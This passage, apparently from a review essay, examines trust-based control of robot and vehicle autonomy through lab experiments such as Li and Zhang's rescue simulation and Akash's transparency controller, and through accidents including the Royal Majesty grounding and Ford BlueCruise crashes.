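Changing these scales during operation can make the controls unstable when signals are delayed in both directions. Saeidi and colleagues prevent this by keeping the system passive, meaning it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. Their proof concerns the motion of the robot and the hand controller, so it would hold even if the trust figures were wrong.

Saeidi and colleagues tested a trust-based method of allocating autonomy in an experiment with 30 people. Task performance was 12.8 per cent higher and workload 10.7 per cent lower than when operators allocated autonomy themselves. Operators were also more satisfied with the trust-based method than with one that allocated autonomy optimally, and trusted it 10.1 per cent more. In their abstract, the researchers claim better performance and lower workload only over manual allocation, so the trial supports a modest case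 for following trust. People may prefer a robot that shares control roughly as they would, even when another rule would optimise the result. That preference matters if operators would otherwise switch the robot off.

Blending can also go wrong when the operator and the automatic controller steer in different directions. Suppose the operator steers 20 degrees to the left of a pillar and the controller steers 20 degrees to the right. With the robot's share of control at 0.9, the robot passes 16 degrees to the right, and at 0.1 it passes 16 degrees to the left. At 0.5 it drives straight into the pillar. A proportional gate would create this hazard for operators with moderate trust, even if their trust matched the robot's capability.

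*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) addresses disagreements of this kind in a semi-autonomous mobile robot. Its control scheme estimates trust in both directions with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with noisy measurements and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. A controller then continuously adjusts the degree of automation. Twenty people used both this scheme and one that switched between two control modes. Workload was 14.3 per cent lower and usability 9.9 per cent higher with the trust-based scheme.

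The trust-based scheme differed from the alternative in being both gradual and sensitive to trust. People might have found a gradual scheme based only on the robot's tracking error just as comfortable. Workload and usability also don't test the critics' argument, since an operator who trusts a faulty robot too much may find it very easy to use.

Car designers have taken up the same idea. *Mutual trust based human-machine shared steering control of intelligent vehicles* (2025) notes that designers rarely consider the trust between driver and automatic controller when they divide authority over the steering. Using trust in both directions could limit the damage from mistaken trust. Suppose, for illustration, that the controller's share of the steering is the average of the driver's trust in the controller and one minus the controller's rating of the driver. An alert driver, rated 0.9, who trusts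 the controller at 0.9 would give it a share of 0.5, and so would a drowsy driver, rated 0.2, who trusts it at 0.2. A one-way gate, which uses only the driver's trust, would give it 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Averaging is safer in both cases if the driver is better than the controller when alert and worse when drowsy. The rating of the driver must be accurate, because a controller that mistook a cautious driver for a drowsy one would take control from someone who was driving well.

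### Choosing between robots by trust

Trust can also determine which of an operator's robots does each task. *Trust-based Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) for High-Level Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Wang, 2020) reports on a project for the United States Air Force that keeps a separate estimate of a supervisor's trust in each robot. The estimate combines the robot's performance with evidence such as the supervisor stepping in to take control, so "trust" here does mean the supervisor's attitude. A planner then searches for the allocation of tasks with the greatest total trust. According to Wang's earlier slides, more trusted robots get more tasks. *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems* (Wang, 2018) describes a related design in which computed trust determines which robot leads a group.

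Lock-in works differently when robots compete for tasks. Suppose a planner always gives the task to the more trusted of two robots, and trust follows the simple equation with *k* at 0.1. Robot A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and its operator trusts it at 0.7. Robot B succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but its operator trusts it at only 0.6. Two failures in a row by A lower its trust to 0.57, so B gets a turn and a chance to earn more trust. If trust in B had started at 0.3, A would have to fail nine times in a row before B got a turn, and the chance of that is about one in 50,000. The better robot would therefore stay idle if its operator severely distrusted it, though mild distrust would soon correct itself.

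Wang's project also uses trust to decide when to switch between manual and automatic planning of a robot's route. While a person plans by hand, a monitor checks the robot's actual path against the safety requirements, and an automatic planner takes over if the monitor finds a violation. This limits the harm from an operator who distrusts the robot and plans badly, but not from one who trusts it too much. Wang demonstrated these methods in simulations that included human input and trust ratings but did not compare the allocation rule with an alternative in a group of operators.

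### Li and Zhang's rescue experiment

Li and Zhang's study is the clearest test of a controller that estimates the operator's attitude and sets the robot's autonomy accordingly. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, which Lee and See would call an intention. The controller has to infer trust from messages alone because the operator is in another place, where it can't observe facial expressions or eye movements.

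They use relational event modelling, a method from the study of social networks. Every message that one team member could send another has a rate, meaning how often it tends to occur. The rate depends on four things:

- inertia, or how often the sender has sent that message before;
- reciprocity, or how often the other party has been sending messages back;
- whether the sender is the human;
- the human's trust in the robot.

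Li and Zhang first fit the weight of each factor using messages and trust ratings from a practice stage. They then hold the weights fixed, and as new messages arrive, the controller uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each level of trust.

Suppose the practice data show that an operator asks a robot what it is doing in 20 per cent of minutes when trust is high (0.9) and in 60 per cent when trust is low (0.2). The controller starts by treating the two levels as equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.55. After three minutes without a question, high trust is eight times as probable as low trust, and the estimate rises to 0.82. Under the rule *a* = *T*, the robot would override about four in five conflicting orders. The estimate would rise just as much if the operator were silent because they were busy treating a victim, since none of the four factors represents workload.

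Sixteen students each directed two robots in a computer simulation of the earthquake rescue. In the practice stage, one robot had an autonomy level of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Participants played as many rounds as they liked and rated their trust in each robot out of ten. They then completed six trials under two conditions, whose order Li and Zhang balanced across participants. In the baseline condition, each robot's autonomy stayed at the level of trust the participant had reported. In the other, the controller kept updating its estimate of trust and adjusted autonomy to match, and the robots also tried to build or repair trust, for example by explaining why they were departing from an order and asking for confirmation.

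A trial counted as a success if the team finished without a gas explosion. With continuous adjustment and repair, nearly every trial succeeded, significantly more than in the baseline (*p* < .001). Participants also sent fewer commands (*p* < .05). They rated this system higher on all five questions about the collaboration, including how much they trusted the robots' awareness of the situation, and all 16 said they would choose it for future work. The time taken did not differ significantly, but Li and Zhang timed only successful trials, in which participants may already have been close to the best possible strategy.

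Li and Zhang explain the result by noting that participants tended to start with little trust in the robots. The baseline robots therefore kept obeying orders that conflicted with their own plans, even though only the robots could sense the gas. If a participant with trust of 0.3 twice ordered a baseline robot away from a leak, it would stay both times with probability 0.09, compared with 0.81 for a robot with autonomy of 0.9.

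The critics could cite this baseline as evidence, because it is also a trust gate, set once and never revised, and under it a poor first impression led to explosions. The trial therefore compared a trust gate that could not change with one that could change and had additional help. It does not show that either would beat a robot with no gate. Since the robots' reasoning was sound throughout, a robot fixed at 0.9 for everyone might have prevented as many explosions as the adaptive system.

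The trial also changed two things at once, since the successful robots both updated their estimate of trust and talked to participants about what they were doing. A message about danger in a building would help a participant choose better orders even if the robot's autonomy never changed. Separating these effects would take four conditions: fixed or updated autonomy, each with and without the messages.

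The experiment's most important limit is that it studied only disuse. Participants began with too little trust in robots that deserved more, and nobody trusted a faulty robot too much. If the gas sensor had raised false alarms, a message citing the danger would have been persuasive but wrong, and it would have raised both the participant's trust and the robot's autonomy.

The drop in commands means less work for the operator if the robots are reliable, but fewer attempts to check or correct them if they are not. Li and Zhang's estimator may raise its estimate of trust when the operator asks fewer questions, depending on what it learned in practice. A convincing explanation could then reduce the operator's questions, which could raise the estimate and give the robot more autonomy, although nothing had happened to show that the robot was right.

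### Setting autonomy by competence

The robot in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* is a useful comparison because its controller does not use the operator's trust, which the researchers only recorded. The robot has two modes, remote control and autonomous navigation. A planner works out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, and the controller switches modes if the robot's actual speed differs enough from this. The operator can also switch modes at any time.

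Ten people used this system, and ten others used one in which only the operator could switch modes. Both groups drove a simulated robot to a disaster victim and back, five times. During each run, an extra task distracted the operator for 30 seconds, and noise in the robot's laser scanner disrupted its navigation for another 30. In the group whose robot could switch modes itself, average trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale between the first run and the last. In the other group it rose from 4.35 to 4.55, an increase that was not statistically significant. The groups' trust did not differ significantly overall, and both spent more than three-quarters of their time in autonomous mode.

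Another result relevant to lock-in concerns people's internal locus of control, the belief that their own actions determine what happens to them. Among operators who had sole control of the switch, those with a stronger internal locus trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.67). *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* found no significant relationship in the group whose robot could take over. The researchers suggest that people learn to trust a robot by handing control to it, which operators with a strong internal locus are reluctant to do. If so, a robot that sometimes takes over because of its measured performance gives these operators evidence they would not have sought. With ten people in each group, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

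Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) tested a similar switching controller with a simulated robot and then with a real one. They found that operators who could change the level of autonomy themselves navigated better than operators limited to a single mode, such as pure remote control. So even if a controller that adjusts autonomy to trust outperformed remote control, that would not show it was better than letting operators set the autonomy themselves.

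Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation*, propose a way to allocate individual tasks by competence. Each task needs certain capabilities, and the robot estimates those of every team member from past successes and failures. They call the estimated probability of success artificial trust, to distinguish it from a person's natural trust. In the simplest version of their rule, the robot computes for each team member:

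expected reward = probability of success × reward for success − cost of using that team member

Each task goes to the robot or the operator, whichever has the higher expected reward. In the search example, with equal costs and accurate estimates, this rule would give every task to the one more likely to succeed at it. The robot would get the hard tasks only if the cost of the operator's time exceeded the cost of the robot's by more than 30% of the reward for a success.

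This rule makes the comparison that a proportional trust gate leaves out, and it treats different functions separately. Bad luck can still lock a robot out of a kind of task, as it can under an all-or-nothing gate. Ali and colleagues propose the rule but report no trial of it. They plan to add the person's own trust and a way for the person and the robot to negotiate when they disagree about who should do a task.

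### Acting on trust instead of following it

A robot could also try to correct mistaken trust. Whether this breaks the loop depends on whether the robot gives the operator better evidence or just changes the operator's trust without it.

Ali and colleagues describe an automated car, from a study by Azevedo-Sa and others, that compared its driver's trust with its own capability and reduced the mismatch by speaking to the driver. Unlike a trust gate, such a system uses capability as well as trust, so it can distinguish over-trust from justified trust and act against errors in both directions. But the correction depends on how accurately the car estimates its own capability. If a car overestimated its ability to see in fog, it would persuade a rightly cautious driver to trust it.

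In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues built a system that gives people evidence they can check. It varies a robot's transparency, meaning how much information the robot gives along with its advice. Participants in an online simulation had to search 15 buildings per mission as quickly as possible, and on average half the buildings contained gunmen. Searching in light armour took three seconds but added a 20-second penalty if gunmen were present. Searching in heavy armour took seven seconds and was always safe. The robot recommended light or heavy armour and was right 70 per cent of the time.

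At low transparency, participants saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

Akash and colleagues fitted a partially observable Markov decision process to data from 196 people. In this kind of model, hidden states change from step to step and a controller infers them from what it can observe. Akash and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model of this kind that included trust had improved the performance of human-robot teams. The hidden states in their own model were high or low trust and high or low workload. The controller inferred trust from whether people followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to answer. In the fitted model, people with high trust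 followed the advice 98 per cent of the time and people with low trust rejected it more than 99 per cent of the time, so "trust" meant almost the same as agreeing. If a participant saw a gunman in the thermal images and sensibly ignored the robot, this would register in the model as a loss of trust.

Given the penalties, the robot's advice deserved different amounts of trust in different cases. When it recommended light armour, gunmen were present 30 per cent of the time. Following that advice therefore led to an average penalty of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23, or 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A person with no other information should have worn heavy armour whatever the robot advised. Yet the model estimated an 87 per cent chance that a participant began with high trust.

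When trust was high, the controller did the opposite of a trust gate. When Akash and colleagues told it to value correct decisions much more than speed, it showed the thermal images to people it estimated to have very high trust. This gave the people most likely to follow bad advice the best chance of noticing the problem. In three of the four kinds of situation in the fitted model, high transparency was also the most likely to move people from high trust to low.

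They tested three versions of the controller, which differed in the weight they gave to correctness relative to speed, on two further groups of 100 and 97 people. Participants made the best decisions when the robot always used high transparency, but they answered more slowly than with low or medium transparency. With all three controllers, decision quality and speed fell between the results for fixed high and fixed low transparency. One controller led to better decisions but slower answers than fixed medium transparency.

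The controller therefore let designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed. To show that estimating trust contributed anything, the researchers would need to compare the controller with a robot that gave the same amount of information at moments unrelated to the person's trust. The experiment also tested only part of the loop, because the robot advised on every building and people saw its advice even when they distrusted it. The researchers measured people's decisions and speed, but not whether their trust became better calibrated for later missions.

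Li and Zhang's repair messages do less to break the loop. They can end locked-in distrust by persuading the operator to give the robot a chance, after which the operator can judge it by its work. But they do not reveal the robot's failures to an operator who trusts it too much. Akash and colleagues' thermal images could reveal those failures, but only if the operator looks at the images and understands them.

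### A trial that would test the argument

None of the experiments above deliberately made operators trust the robot too much in some cases and too little in others, and then compared a robot that adjusted its autonomy to that trust with one whose autonomy was fixed or depended on competence. Such a trial would be feasible with the methods these researchers already use.

Every participant would work with the same robot, which would be better than a person at some tasks and worse at others, so that both misuse and disuse could occur. Before the main trials, some participants would watch the robot only succeed and others would watch it only fail, as in the driving experiment by Ayoub and colleagues. A questionnaire would confirm that their trust really differed. The researchers would then randomly assign the participants in each group to different rules for the robot's autonomy:

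- a gate that follows each participant's estimated trust;
- a fixed level that is the same for everyone;
- a level that depends on the robot's measured success at each kind of task;
- a switch that the participant controls;
- a replay of the levels that the gate produced for somebody else.

The replay would show whether any effect came from following a person's own trust or from changing the autonomy level during the work. The robots would offer no apologies or explanations, so that such messages could not cause differences in performance. Halfway through, the researchers would degrade one of the robot's functions without telling anyone, to measure how quickly each arrangement responded.

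Strict amplification predicts that participants with mistaken trust would fail more often with the gate than with the switch. Lock-in predicts that the groups' difference in trust would also last longer with the gate. How much longer depends on the kind of gate. Suppose the robot's overall success rate is 0.6, the groups start with trust of 0.9 and 0.3, and trust follows the simple equation with *k* at 0.1. If the robot always did 60 per cent of the tasks and participants saw every result, the difference would shrink from 0.60 to 0.17 after 20 tasks. With a proportional gate it would shrink to about 0.20, which would be hard to distinguish from 0.17 in a trial of ordinary size. With an all-or-nothing gate set at 0.6, the distrustful group would never see the robot work, and the difference would still be about 0.3.

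The trial would have to be larger than most of those described here. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups requires about 64 people in each. Testing two kinds of mistaken trust under five rules would take ten groups, or 640 people. The trials of robots that set their autonomy by trust had between 16 and 30 participants. Akash and colleagues recruited more than 400 people online for their three studies, so a simulated version is feasible. However, participants who risk only a time penalty may watch a robot less carefully than a rescuer would.

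## Evidence from automation in everyday use and from accidents

People who use automation at sea or on the road have more to lose than volunteers who risk only a time penalty. They usually set its autonomy by hand, so their trust affects how much the machine does even though no controller measures that trust. Accidents and everyday use therefore show what mistaken trust can do without a trust gate, and whether operators act on evidence that a gate would not use, such as an unexpected light on the horizon. The strict claim of amplification depends on operators acting on such evidence. If people who trust a machine too much also disregard every other warning, a gate has little good judgement to override.

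### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The navigator tested the equipment, found it in good order and set the autopilot to follow a programmed track using positions from a GPS satellite receiver. Within about an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current.

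The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected the receiver to a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions while wind and sea pushed the ship off course to the west.

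The crew had two apparent checks on the GPS position. Every hour, the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a chart, but took that position from the same GPS receiver. An autopilot alarm would also sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. In the terms of the earlier models, the system appeared to succeed every time. A check can correct trust only if it uses a separate source of evidence. The ship had such a source, a receiver for radio signals from stations on land, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the two receivers.

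As the ship approached the coast on the evening of 10 June, the signs of trouble multiplied:

- At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare prevented him from confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 nautical miles west of the lanes.
- At about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket Island and not normally visible from the lanes. The second officer, who was now on watch, did nothing.
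- At about 21:45, the captain asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. He said yes, although he had not. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar might have missed the buoy.
- Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.
- At about 22:20, the ship veered unexpectedly and he switched to manual steering.
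- At 22:25, the ship ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket, some 17 miles from where the officers thought they were.

Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Lee and See cite the grounding as an example of people trusting automation when they should not. But nobody measured the officers' trust. The NTSB inferred it from their testimony and actions, and suggested only that they may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. That could explain the chief officer's behaviour, as he had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship. That explanation is less convincing for the second officer, who had been standing watches alone for about three weeks. He may have picked up his confidence from colleagues, or from a detailed electronic map that showed the ship exactly where it should have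 been.

The officers' trust may not have been too high on average. A receiver that works for three and a half years deserves a lot of trust, and a performance gate would also have given the autopilot full autonomy. The officers' mistake was not watching for a rare failure. According to the NTSB, the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. The autopilot could have done this without an estimate of anyone's trust.

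The grounding only partly supports the critics of trust gates. The second officer was free to act on the red lights, the missing buoy and the white water but acted on none of them, so a gate could hardly have made him rely on the autopilot more. A gate might have mattered at 22:20, when he took over as soon as the ship veered, though he was still too late to prevent the grounding. If trust followed the simple equation with *k* at 0.1, one failure would have lowered it only from 0.95 to 0.855, and an all-or-nothing gate set at 0.6 would have left the autopilot on.

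Trust was also only one of several influences. The NTSB named overreliance as part of the probable cause, along with the cruise line's poor training, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

### Drivers who stop supervising partial automation

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The driver decides when to switch it on, within limits the manufacturer sets.

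NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's version, Autopilot, for nearly three years. In 2024 it concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. This amounts to over-trust, although crashes and a system's design are only indirect evidence of what drivers expect. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency had reviewed 956 crashes. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to react but failed to brake or steer out of danger. They were probably not paying attention, but the figure does not show why.

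NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers, finding that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that gave them so much freedom. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot and acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA then opened another investigation to determine whether the recall had solved the problem.

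The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concerns Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise at about 75 miles per hour hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the other driver. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the lane for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, but neither he nor the car braked or steered.

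In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, the last time for 0.2 seconds. He had received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds. Yet the car's monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout the last five seconds. A brief glance at the road was enough to restart the timer for its alerts. A trust estimator that used the same readings would have wrongly classified him as watchful.

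The NTSB attributed the crash partly to the driver's overreliance on automation. It inferred this from his glances, the alerts and signs that he understood the system's limits. He had told Ford that he was paying attention to the road, and he later declined an interview through his lawyer. The NTSB uses "overreliance" to mean much the same as misuse, which is a kind of behaviour. Drivers can look at a map for too long even in a car without automation, so the evidence that he failed to supervise the system is much stronger than the evidence that he trusted it too much.

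Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, and both of the other drivers died. The Ford was travelling at about 72 miles per hour where the limit was 45. Its driver was facing forwards but probably using a phone held in front of her, which the monitoring system could not distinguish from watching the road. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. It found that the probable cause was impairment combined with distraction "stemming from overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. But investigators could not interview her and did not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. Because alcohol, speed and probably a phone were also involved, the crash is weak evidence about trust.

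Comparing many cars avoids the peculiarities of single crashes. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of Nissan and BMW vehicles. After allowing for other differences, the study found that vehicles with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar vehicles with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Partial automation may have had no safety benefit, or driver inattention may have cancelled it out. The study compared vehicles by their equipment, so it cannot separate these explanations.

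### When people reject automation or switch it off

The evidence of disuse is thinner. Lee and See, citing a 1988 work by Zuboff, mention that some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefits, but give no figures. Calling this disuse also assumes that the controllers did the work better than the operators. People who prefer manual control are sometimes right, as they were in the hospital delivery experiment.

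Figures exist for shipping, but they combine misuse with disuse. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents, which found that poor knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 per cent of them. The most common problem was misuse or non-use of radar. The study attributed these errors to a lack of knowledge, so distrust may have had little to do with them.

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had in effect switched off the ship's depth alarm. It was set to 0 metres, the setting for harbours, where it would otherwise sound continuously, and nobody changed it after the ship left port. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it would have sounded several times before the grounding, possibly as much as 40 minutes before. The crew were relying too much on one device while another that could have exposed the mistake was useless. The harbour setting was meant to avoid nuisance alarms, so the crew did not necessarily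 distrust the depth gauge.

Designers who try to prevent false alarms can also make a system less useful. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's sensors detected a stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but the automatic emergency brakes did not engage. The NTSB thinks the detection probably came from radar alone, which can mistake a bridge for an obstacle, so the system may have treated the evidence as too weak to justify braking. Frequent false braking would be dangerous and give drivers a reason to turn the feature off. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting them do so, although the San Antonio driver had left it on.

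People may also leave a feature unused because it is off when they buy the product. The San Antonio car could call the emergency services after a crash, but only if the driver had enabled this in a menu. It made no call, so he probably had not enabled it. A controller that treated low use as a sign of low trust would misjudge how much drivers like him trust the feature.

### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

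Researchers need to follow the same people for months to learn whether they adjust after a close call or settle into a habit. Accident investigations usually concentrate on the few hours before the accident, but they contain some clues about this.

The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS had given bad positions before, in episodes known as chopping. The officers could usually recognise these because the radar map moved erratically and the position alarm sounded. They learned from this to expect an alarm when the system failed. When the antenna cable came loose, no alarm sounded and they saw no reason for doubt. Their experience of obvious failures may have made them more confident whenever the system gave no warning.

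The NTSB compares this to what Wiener and Curry called a primary–backup inversion, in which people come to depend on an alarm that should only back up their own checks. It found the same pattern in a 1987 crash in Michigan, where a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off with the wings in the wrong configuration. The crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves.

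In San Antonio, the driver responded to alerts, but their effect did not last. Earlier in the trip, he had twice put his hands back on the wheel within two seconds of a prompt. The two alerts for looking away came 21 seconds apart. He must have looked back at the road after the first, or the car would have issued stronger warnings, but he was soon looking at the screen again. This resembles a habit, but a few minutes of driving cannot show how he would have behaved after a near miss.

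People may learn little from rare failures, even those they notice. Suppose a driver makes 40 trips a month, and the car makes a frightening mistake once in every 400 trips. If trust follows the simple equation with *k* at 0.1 and each trip counts as one result, the mistake lowers trust from almost 1 to about 0.9. After 44 more trips, or about five weeks, trust has recovered 99 per cent of that drop. The driver therefore has almost full confidence in the car for nearly nine months out of every ten. A real scare might affect trust more than the equation predicts.

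Car manufacturers already collect data that could test this. One Ford programme records data every second from some cars on approved roads, such as their speed, whether BlueCruise is on and any alerts for looking away. Researchers could identify near misses from sudden braking, then compare each driver's use of BlueCruise and number of alerts in the months before and after. They would need to include drivers who gave up on the system, because leaving them out would make people seem less responsive to failures than they are.

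Similar questions arise with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions such as editing files. Users can approve each action or approve many in advance. If experienced users approved more in advance, that alone would not show that they trusted the agent too much. For example, a new user might review 100 actions and reject five. A year later, the same user might let the agent carry out 100 actions without approval but interrupt it eight times. The user now grants more autonomy but also intervenes more, because they supervise the agent's work instead of approving it. If the interruptions fell to one, the agent might have improved, or the user might have stopped looking. Researchers could separate these explanations only by counting the mistakes that nobody caught.

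### What accident records leave out

Accident reports cover cases where relying on automation went wrong, so they leave out the crews that relied entirely on GPS and arrived safely. In the 78 Autopilot crashes, drivers had time to react and did not. To measure how much inattention raised the risk, researchers would need to know how often drivers who arrived safely were just as inattentive. If the rates were the same, inattention would not explain why some drivers crashed and others did not.

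Official crash data are even less likely to show disuse. Federal rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. If a driver distrusts the system and never turns it on, their crash will not appear in these data, even if the system would have prevented it. The data therefore include many crashes that might involve over-trust and almost none that could involve distrust, however common each is on the road.

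The number of reports also depends on how manufacturers find out about crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, and it learned of most of them from data its cars transmit. Ford had no such system and found out about the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of these crashes, so the totals don't reliably show which company's drivers are most complacent.

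Even a complete record would not separate the effect of trust from other influences. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the things that shape what people believe about automation, and advertising may have a similar effect before a driver has used the system. A driver may also look away because of a difficult route or a confusing screen. Investigators see the combined result and have to infer the causes from it.

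### Where accidents and experiments agree

The accidents resemble the laboratory experiments most closely in how people miss failures. Like some of the participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, the *Royal Majesty*'s officers seem to have looked at contradicting information without taking it in. They plotted positions from a screen that also showed "SOL" and "DR". They knew what these letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

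The accidents fit less well with the experiments on workload, in which people missed failures mainly when they had other work to do. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had calm seas, good visibility and light duties, and still missed the failure for the whole voyage. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that operators with little to do might not monitor the system. Boredom on repeated watches may distract people as much as extra work does, and a laboratory session may be too short to cause that boredom. The ship's failure was also harder to notice because the main display looked normal.

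Trust probably also adjusts more slowly outside the laboratory, where operators have to work out for themselves that the machine has failed. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Ayoub and colleagues, people learned the outcome of every trial, so their trust could respond quickly. The second officer got no such feedback. He had some unfamiliar lights and a missing buoy, which he could blame on the radar, and a map that showed the ship on course.
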